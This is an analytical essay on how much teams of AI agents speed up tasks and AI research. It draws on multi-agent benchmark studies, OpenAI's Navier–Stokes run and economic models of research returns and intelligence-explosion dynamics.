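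The gain from repetition is proportional to σ, so it is small for an agent whose attempts all score about the same. Wang and colleagues saw this with GPT-5.6-sol, whose scores were high but varied little from run to run.

### What a comparison holds fixed

Researchers often report that a larger team scored higher than a smaller one. Whether this means the larger team can do more depends on whether the comparison held the deadline, the agent-hours or neither fixed.

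Suppose one agent and a team of six agents each get 10 hours to do the port. The team finishes in 9 hours. After 10 hours, the lone agent has fixed the interfaces, ported two modules and finished two-thirds of another. The team scores far higher, but only because it is faster. With another 14 hours, the lone agent would finish too.

| What stayed the same | Example | What a higher score for the larger or more cooperative team shows |
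|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 128 agents or one, 6 hours each | The team gets further by the deadline, which may be speed alone |
| Agent-hours | Two agents for 6 hours or one for 12 | Working in parallel uses the same compute better |
| Both | Ten teams of ten or 100 lone agents, 12 hours each | Cooperating beats working alone for the same number of agents |
| Neither | One large run with nothing to compare it with | Nothing about the number of agents |

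### Ten teams of ten

Wang and colleagues held both fixed. They used 12 automatically scored tasks, including speeding up code for graphics chips, completing proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, and finding a source of groundwater contamination. Agents worked for 12 hours, or 6 on a cybersecurity task, and all used Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model.

For each task, about 100 agents worked alone and another 100 worked in ten teams of ten. The teams had no manager or assigned roles. Members could post findings to a shared forum and read each other's posts. A team's score was the best score of any member. The ten teams together had the same deadline and the same total compute as the 100 lone agents.

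The table shows six of the tasks. Each has its own scale, and higher is better on all of them.

| Task | Average lone agent | Average team of ten | Best of 100 lone agents | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing Lean proofs | 3.5 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Classifying nodes in a graph | 52.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Locating contamination | 49.1 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Placing advertisements on a grid | 62.0 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
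| Choosing training data to label | 0.451 | 0.530 | 0.560 | 0.550 |
| Fast text generation on a chip | 0.72 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

The teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. More than half of that gain comes from the Lean proofs, where the teams' best score was almost three times the lone agents' best. On the other 11 tasks, the average gain was 12%.

The best-of-N model explains how the teams can win with a tenth as many attempts. Going from 100 attempts to ten reduces a_N from 2.51 to 1.54, so it costs 0.97 standard deviations. A team pays for itself if working together raises the average score by more than that. On the graph task, the average team scored 2.3 standard deviations higher than the average agent:

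best of 100 agents ≈ 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7 (measured: 81.5)

best of ten teams ≈ 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1 (measured: 95.1)

The model predicted the winner on 9 of the 12 tasks. It did badly where scores weren't close to normally distributed, for example because many runs failed or because good runs clustered just below a maximum score.

Teams lost on two tasks when the budget was 100 agents. On the text-generation task, almost every attempt scored zero, so the agents had little to share. On the data-labelling task, they lost by only 0.01. A single team of ten was riskier than ten teams. It beat the best of ten lone agents on 8 tasks and lost on 4, in two cases because some teams did much worse than others.

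On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a team of 100 agents, ten teams of ten beat it by 8% to 30%. On two of those tasks, the team of 100 also scored below the best of 100 lone agents. The forum posts suggest that copying is the reason. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying lets a small team build on its best result, like the agents that share every step of the port, but it can also draw a large team towards one solution too early.

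The exact sizes are uncertain. Wang and colleagues ran the 100-agent team only once or twice per task. Its forum listed only the newest 100 posts and any unread ones, while small teams saw the full list, so a better forum might have helped. Teams of ten ran only 10 or 11 times per task, so the best-of-ten figure rests on one or two exceptional runs. The best team size also varied. On the graph task, two teams of 50 both reached the maximum score of 100, while twenty teams of five did worse than lone agents.

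Adding a manager made teams worse on all three tasks that Wang and colleagues analysed. The manager assigned the work and collected reports, and the workers couldn't talk to one another. On the contamination task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the average of 76.5 for teams without a manager. The workers had to wait for the manager, which lengthened the chain of dependent steps.

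Teams also had a smaller advantage with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams of ten clearly led on two of the eight tasks, led on a third by a margin that shrank to 2%, and tied with lone agents on three. Lone agents did slightly better on the Lean proofs, and they led on the cybersecurity task until they and the teams both reached the top score.

### Two agents for 6 hours or one for 12

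Wang and colleagues also compared runs with equal agent-hours but different deadlines, on the graph task only. A lone agent's average score was 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12, so the second 6 hours added only 0.7 points. Teams of two scored 57.4 after 6 hours, which is also 12 agent-hours.

The better of two agents that worked separately for 6 hours scored 57.6, about the same as the team, so the extra score came from having a second attempt rather than from collaborating. The second attempt helped because the first had stopped making progress. More time on one chain of steps is useful only while the agent can still find a productive next step.

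The 6-hour scores come from the halfway point of 12-hour runs. An agent that knew it had only 6 hours might have worked differently.

### A thousand agents under a six-hour deadline

In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) fixed only the deadline. Their teams of agents had 6 hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch, without internet access. The agents could run the original program but couldn't read its code. Zhan and colleagues chose the five hardest programs in a benchmark of 200, including the document converter pandoc and the video tool FFmpeg.

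Agensh has no orchestrator, and every agent starts with the same instructions apart from an identifying number. An agent reads what the others have found, posts a claim on part of the job, and builds that part. It then compares the result with the original program, merges its code, and chooses its next task. Agents also post approaches that failed so that others don't repeat them.

| Agents | Agent-hours (at most) | Tests passed, average of five programs | Tests passed, pandoc |
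|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 48 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 188 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 700 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | 4,800 | – | 55.1% |

The agent-hours follow from the launch schedule. Zhan and colleagues started one agent every 30 seconds for the first hour and one every 3 seconds after that, to stop agents claiming the same work at the start. The last of the 1,024 agents started at about 1 hour 45 minutes. With 45 minutes left, all agents were told to finish merging and start nothing new, so the last arrivals had about three and a half hours to build. In a larger team, the last arrivals would have had even less time.

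Eight agents used eight times as much compute as one for a gain of 1.4 percentage points. On pandoc, 1,024 agents used about seven times as much compute as 128 for a gain of 4.1 points.

Larger teams also reached 30% sooner. On pandoc, 128 agents were above 30% at the 30-minute checkpoint, 32 agents at 60 minutes and eight agents at 90 minutes. The lone agent was still below 30% after two hours but finished at 33.9%, so it used at most 6 agent-hours to reach 30%. The eight agents had used nearly 8 agent-hours by the 60-minute checkpoint, when they were still below 30%. The lone agent therefore took the longest to reach 30% but used the fewest agent-hours.

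Zhan and colleagues describe the number of agents as a new way to scale AI systems, but their results support only the narrower conclusion that a larger team gets further in 6 hours. Nobody ran the lone agent for 48 or 700 hours. It might have caught up, or it might have stalled as the lone agents did on the graph task.

The logs show how the agents coordinated without an orchestrator. In a team of 8, agents agreed on an interface and then wrote separate modules to fit it. In a team of 128, they began choosing reviewers by experience. In a team of 1,024, some specialized in merging code. An agent with finished work could ask several of these specialists to merge it, give the work to the first one that responded and cancel the other requests, the same technique as racing copies of a step.

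### Whether smaller teams catch up

Running the same teams with several deadlines can show whether a larger team does better only because it works faster. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 5.5, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, which describes results from the model's system card. Going from one agent to 10 brought the biggest improvement, and larger teams added much less. With two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when given more time.

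On that evidence, the extra 70 to 90 agents saved time. They could still be worth paying for if the deadline really is two hours.

Another way to test for speed is to give a lone agent as much compute as the team. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as an organization, in which one agent hires up to eight others and they coordinate through a message board. The whole organization shared one reward, and a time limit made parallel work worthwhile. The researchers compared the eight-hire organization with a single agent that had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the organization, and with eight agents that worked separately before another copy of the model chose one answer.

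The organization, the agent with extra tokens, and the eight separate agents reached similar average scores. On the 11 benchmarks where the organization beat an ordinary single agent, the agent with extra tokens achieved about four-fifths of the same gain. Across 14 benchmarks, the organization beat the eight separate agents by less than a point on average.

The difference was in time, with the single agent with extra tokens taking about three times as long as the organization and the eight separate agents about 1.8 times as long. All of the single agent's tokens were on the critical path, compared with 26% to 50% of the organization's on most benchmarks. The eight separate agents were slower than the organization because each did the whole task and the final choice had to wait for the slowest.

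Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from the logs. They assumed that every agent reads 15,000 and writes 50 tokens a second, added the measured time of each tool call, and used the total for the agent that finished last. They followed the method in the Opus 5.5 system card, which removes delays caused by busy servers.

The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Benchmark | One agent | One agent, extra tokens | Eight separate agents | Organization of up to eight hires |
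|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 33.0% | 25.2% | 37.0% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (hard web searches) | 19.3% | 20.7% | 35.8% | 28.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 41.6% |

The organization did best on professional work, which agents can divide. Separate attempts did best on web searches, where at least one of eight attempts often succeeds and the right answer is easy to recognize. On command-line tasks, the organization did worse than one agent.

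Teams of agents may be able to do things that a lone agent can't, however much time it has. In September, researchers from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley found that teams beat individual agents on certain benchmarks even when the individuals had plenty of time, and that only a team could finish one of the tasks, according to Understanding AI. Understanding AI treats the question as open because the paper covers only a few examples.

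### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of open questions in mathematics with a $1 million prize each, is whether the speed of a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how its agents produced a proof that it can.

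On 1 September, OpenAI started groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems and a few easier ones, using an unreleased model. Different groups got different versions of each problem. Nearly 100 agents working together for about 50 hours settled a question about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result.

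About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents produced the proof. During the run, OpenAI switched the agents to a further trained version of the model and used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to other groups. Separate groups tried different approaches, which is a form of repetition, and agents within each group collaborated.

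The Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion output tokens. At 50 tokens a second, one instance would need about 82 years to write them. The longest chain of dependent steps can't have taken more than 88 hours. The ratio of these times is about 8,200. Like the idealized speedup, this ratio includes work that a lone agent might not need to do, such as writing the 2.7 million messages that the agents exchanged.

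We can't tell from this run how much the number of agents mattered, because OpenAI didn't repeat it with fewer. Running thousands of agents was too expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". According to Understanding AI, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well.

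Brown gave most of the credit to the model and said, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." His doubt about the last 9,000 agents is consistent with the best-of-N model, in which going from 1,000 to 10,000 independent agents raises the expected best result by only about 0.6 standard deviations. But these agents were exchanging ideas, and nobody has measured how the average quality of such a group changes between 1,000 and 10,000 agents.

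Understanding AI suggests that a single instance might eventually have found the proof and that the other agents mainly saved time. That would be consistent with the Opus 5.5 results, but without a smaller run to compare, it is a guess. A single instance might equally have got stuck.

OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, which GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify. The computer check makes a gap in the reasoning unlikely, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the prize problem. According to TechSpot, outside mathematicians had not yet reviewed the paper when the news came out. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treats the problem as resolved. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

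Credit for the result is also disputed. OpenAI began the effort after hearing a rumour that it later traced to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a different version of the Euler problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Any outside ideas that reached the model would be another reason not to attribute the result to the number of agents.

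### Choosing the number

The dependency graph limits how many agents can usefully split a job, and for the port the limit is six. Any further agents have to repeat the job or collaborate on it, and the planner needs a reliable way to compare their results. Without one, a planner with three attempts at the port can only pick a program at random, which succeeds 49% of the time, the same as a single attempt.

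If a checker exists, a few trial runs can show whether agents should work alone or in teams. Suppose teams of ten pass 82% of the port's tests on average and lone agents pass 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points for both:

| Agents available | Best of the lone agents | Best of the teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.7 | 87.6 |
| 100 | 95.1 | 97.4 |

With 20 agents, 20 separate attempts do slightly better than two teams of ten. With 100 agents, the teams do better. To match separate attempts, teams of ten have to raise the average by 1.30 standard deviations with 20 agents, 0.97 with 100 and 0.73 with 1,000. Having more agents therefore favours teams, provided the planner adds teams instead of enlarging one.

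Five trial runs of each kind would use 55 agents, though, and the measured difference of 12 points could easily be off by 6, which is enough to change the answer with 100 agents. The trial makes sense for a team that ports many programs, but rarely for a single port.

The same money could also buy a better model. Wang and colleagues compared teams of Qwen3.8-27B with five GPT-5.6-sol agents at equal cost on eight tasks, and the teams won on four. On the Lean proofs, a single GPT-5.6-sol agent beat a single team, but eight teams scored 52.0 and five GPT-5.6-sol agents scored 47.9. GPT-5.6-sol's scores varied little between attempts, so extra attempts added little, while the best score among the teams kept rising as more teams ran.

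## Estimating what thousands of agents add to AI research

The port ends when the new program passes its tests, so it has a fixed amount of work and a span that caps the speedup at 2.67. A research programme, such as a company's effort to build better AI models, has no fixed end. The choice of each experiment depends on earlier results, so nobody can draw the dependency graph in advance. Some steps also take days or months of computing time, no matter how many agents are available.

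AI companies already give agents much of this work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures on the share of its own research and development that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

Chan and colleagues also estimate how many agents one company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model writes about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that agents as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's models.

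### The parameter λ

Economists have long studied how much extra researchers add. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies their usual formula, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, to AI research:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the level of the technology they are improving, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The parameter β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology advances. The parameter λ (lambda) measures how much a larger workforce adds. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. They call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

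At a given level of technology, N agents speed up research by a factor of N^λ compared with one agent. One hundred agents give a speedup of 10 if λ is 0.5 and 25 if it is 0.7. They also use more compute than a single agent to make the same progress, with 10 times the agent-hours at λ = 0.5 and 4 times at λ = 0.7.

Duplication alone can produce values like these. If 100 agents each independently pick one of 100 equally promising ideas, they test 63 different ideas on average. Doubling the team to 200 raises that to 87, a 37% increase, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.45.

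Unlike the formula with λ, Amdahl's law puts a ceiling on the speedup. If 5% of the work has to happen in sequence, 100 agents give a speedup of 17, and adding more agents can't raise it above 20. In the formula with λ, at λ = 0.5, 10,000 agents give a speedup of 100 and a million give 1,000.

### Why small teams don't reveal the ceiling

To estimate λ from a test, a researcher divides the logarithm of the speedup by the logarithm of the number of agents. Three agents finish the porting job twice as fast as one, so λ is 0.63. Six agents finish it 2.67 times as fast, so λ is 0.55. One hundred agents are no faster than six, so a test with 100 would give a λ of 0.21. A planner who treated 0.55 as a constant would predict that 100 agents finish 12 times as fast as one, instead of 2.67 times.

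Testing several team sizes may not reveal the ceiling either. The table compares the speedups for a λ of 0.7 with those for a job whose work is 14% serial:

| Agents | λ = 0.7 | 14% serial |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 25 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 631 | 7.1 |

The two curves stay within 8% of each other up to eight agents. With 100 agents they differ by a factor of almost 4, and with 10,000 by a factor of almost 90.

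Agents' running times vary by far more than 8%. On the easiest questions, the finishing times of the three teams that Zhang and colleagues raced imply a standard deviation of about half the mean. With that much variation, telling the curves apart would take roughly 150 runs of each team size. But those runs wouldn't reveal a limit that appears only in larger teams, such as agents waiting for the same computers.

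### Ord's estimate for agent teams

According to Understanding AI, Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which he considers in line with economists' estimates for human teams. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has an ultra setting in which several agents work on parts of a task in parallel.

The range is plausible for teams of the sizes researchers have tested. In the rebuild of pandoc, 128 agents reached 30% of the tests about three times as fast as eight agents, which gives a λ of 0.4. This check is crude because the checkpoints were half an hour apart and only about 60 of the 128 agents had started by the first one.

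We can't extend the range to thousands of agents doing AI research without further evidence. Repeating one task many times shows only the effect of that task's dependency graph. An estimate for research in general would need many kinds of task and teams about as large as those in the forecast.

Understanding AI says λ may rise as companies get better at training agents to cooperate. It also cites the study by Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, in which teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way. AI research often involves such tasks, but many of the checks are experiments that take a lot of computing time.

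### Experiments as the longest chain

Experiments can slow research by adding time to the longest chain of dependent steps and by occupying computers that other experiments need.

Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Suppose a company spends three months on research and then three months training a model that uses the results. If agents did the research 100 times as fast, the cycle would shrink from six months to just over three, less than a twofold speedup. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company could get around this by continuing to improve the same model after its main training run, or by training more efficiently to reach the same level sooner. They say it's unclear how far either approach can go.

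Ord uses "generation time" to mean how long one round of this feedback loop takes. In some models of AI progress, capabilities reach infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, however large each improvement is. Progress can still be very fast with a fixed generation time. If each generation takes three months and the successive improvements are 2-fold, 4-fold, 8-fold and 16-fold, capability grows 1,024-fold in a year.

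Extra agents can also run experiments before knowing whether they will be needed. Suppose each experiment has two possible outcomes, and the outcome determines which experiment comes next. Three agents can run the current experiment and both possible successors at the same time, which advances the research by two steps in the time of one. Seven agents can cover three steps, and in general 2^k − 1 agents can cover k steps. One hundred agents therefore give a speedup of 6, and 10,000 give a speedup of 13, if there are enough computers to run all the experiments at once.

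Computers are often the scarcer resource. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If the supply of computers stays fixed, ten times as many agents can't run ten times as many experiments of the same size. They can only choose better experiments or design ones that use less compute. Running the agents also takes computing time away from experiments.

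Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this limit with the kind of formula that Demirer and colleagues' estimate led to for AI and human effort. If research labour L and compute K have equal weight, the formula is:

pace = (½ × L^−0.2 + ½ × K^−0.2)^−5

With compute fixed at 1, 100 times the labour raises the pace 6-fold, and unlimited labour raises it only to 2⁵ = 32, close to the ceiling of about 30 that Forethought gives. The ceiling depends heavily on the exponent, which nobody has measured well. With an exponent of −0.4 instead of −0.2, the ceiling would be below 6.

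### The case for large gains

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that a feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. In this loop, more efficient software lets a company run more agents on the same computers, and those agents improve the software further. Chan and colleagues make a similar argument.

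Their model assumes full automation and leaves out limits on compute and data. The number of effective researchers is then proportional to software quality A. Putting A in place of L in Jones's formula gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

The supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research. With these values, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

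A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce multiplies the pace by 2.6. Researchers would, on balance, make one another more productive. This is far above Ord's range, and it sits oddly with Chan and colleagues' own list of obstacles, which includes duplicated effort. The choice makes an enormous difference with large numbers of agents. The table gives the speedup at a fixed level of technology:

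| Assumption | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.4, as in Chan and colleagues | 25 | 631 | about 400,000 |
| λ = 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| λ = 0.7, the top of Ord's range | 5 | 25 | 631 |
| λ = 0.5, the bottom of Ord's range | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 5% of the work is serial | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| Fixed compute, exponent −0.2 | 2.8 | 6 | 15 |

Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from the rapid growth in computing power over the same years. This would make their estimates of r too high, and it may also explain the high λ. Their central estimates of r for the three fields range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of the fields include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

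But a lower λ doesn't by itself refute their conclusion, because historical growth rates mainly determine the ratio r. If λ is 0.6 and r stays at 1.39, β must be 0.43. Progress still accelerates, but its pace takes about three years to rise tenfold instead of a year and a half. If β stays at 1.01 instead, r falls to 0.59 and progress slows.

Which case applies depends on whether agents work together worse than people do. Human researchers produced the historical growth, so the first case applies if their λ was also about 0.6. Ord's remark that agent teams resemble human teams is some evidence that it was.

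The model may also understate what better agents add, because it counts gains in capability as additional researchers. Chan and colleagues note that a huge number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius. Ord similarly considers models in which AI only becomes cheaper to run. He calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

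Even so, none of this limits how fast a given number of researchers can make progress. Philip Trammell, writing for Epoch AI, argues that the standard models lack a parameter for bounded parallelizability, meaning a limit on how much research can happen at the same time. Chan and colleagues accept that some problems have to be solved in sequence, and that economists have tested these models mainly on workforces growing by a few percent a year. In an interview with Rob Wiblin (2026), Ord said that AI improving itself probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible.

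### The case for small gains

The futurist Ramez Naam separates speed from what he calls intelligence, the ability to solve harder problems. Drawing on experiments with teams of agents, he accepts that teams solve many problems faster but argues that their gains on harder problems are logarithmic at best, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents adds the same number of points to a score, or fewer.

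If the pace of research were proportional to the logarithm of the number of agents, the feedback loop would die out, because the growth rate of A would be proportional to log A divided by A^β. Even with the low β of 0.43, a rise in A from a thousand to a million would double the logarithm but multiply A^β by almost 20, so the growth rate would fall to about a tenth of its earlier value.

A benchmark score doesn't measure the rate of progress, though. In the best-of-N model, gains from independent attempts also shrink quickly because every agent works on the same problem, whereas a research programme has many problems that agents can spread across. *Understanding AI* adds that speed can turn into capability in AI research, because faster experiments can make the next model smarter even though they don't improve today's agents.

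Naam argues that runaway progress probably depends on conceptual breakthroughs, and that parallel agents seem much better at automated searches than at finding new concepts. If all other work depends on a few hard ideas, solving thousands of easier problems will not shorten the longest chain of dependent steps. Nobody has measured how much of AI research depends on such ideas.

He also uses figures from inside OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. Treating tokens as labour and experiments as output gives a λ of about 0.1, at which doubling output takes 1,024 times the input.

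This comparison probably understates what the tokens added. Even if the supply of computers limits the number of experiments, agents can help by choosing better ones or finding mistakes before a run starts. TheZvi's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* quotes OpenAI's report that the share of research compute devoted to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI notes that such adoption figures don't measure research progress on their own, a caution that applies to both sides of the comparison.

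Naam makes a stronger point when he cites Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace of progress. If that is right, much of the extra labour has gone into offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself today

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop without choosing a λ for agents. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing. In their main calculation, it would if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

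- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate it at about 1.
- the response of research effort to better AI, which is largely unknown.
- the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency. They estimate it at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks.

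The second number therefore has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means a model that scores one point higher on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues take the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even if it were true, productivity would have risen only 9% per point. On this estimate, the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Naam's own calibration puts its strength even lower, at a fifth to a tenth of what is necessary.

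An average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the first eight points each raised productivity by 3%, the last eight would each have to add about 15%, which is close to the threshold, to reach the fourfold total. Cunningham and colleagues say the gain per point is probably rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their paper also gives a way to estimate what extra agents add. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, 1% more agents raises research effort by 1% times the agents' share of the budget. If agents take 10% of the budget, doubling their number raises research effort by only about 7%, because people and experiments make up the rest. No public data show the actual share, and it is probably rising.

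A similar limit applies when AI can improve only part of the process. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, two necessary processes each use half of the compute. If agents make one of them 100 times as efficient, overall efficiency rises by a factor of only 1.98, and progress then stalls unless AI can also improve the other. They call this a growth spurt.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes running more agents from having better ones. Making AI more efficient is like adding automated researchers, and eventually the tasks that AI can't do hold up progress. More capable AI can take over some of those tasks. If people have to do 20% of the work, and that work can't overlap with the rest, unlimited agents give a speedup of at most 5. Better agents that cut this share to 5% raise the limit to 20.

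According to Understanding AI, Noam Brown of OpenAI doesn't think swarms of agents will make AI research 100 times as fast any time soon, but he didn't rule out three times. With a λ between 0.5 and 0.7, a threefold speedup takes 5 to 9 times the labour, and a hundredfold speedup takes 720 to 10,000 times. OpenAI has already run about 10,000 agents on one problem. If thousands of agents bring only a threefold gain, something other than their number, probably experiments or human decisions, must be limiting the speed of research.

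Companies could test this directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, which they acknowledge would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers would add 20% and doubling the compute 50%, the λ for researchers alone would be 0.26, and a company with money to spend should buy computers for experiments before it runs more agents. These answers would cover only one doubling, however, and a forecast for 10,000 times the labour has to extend them over more than 13.
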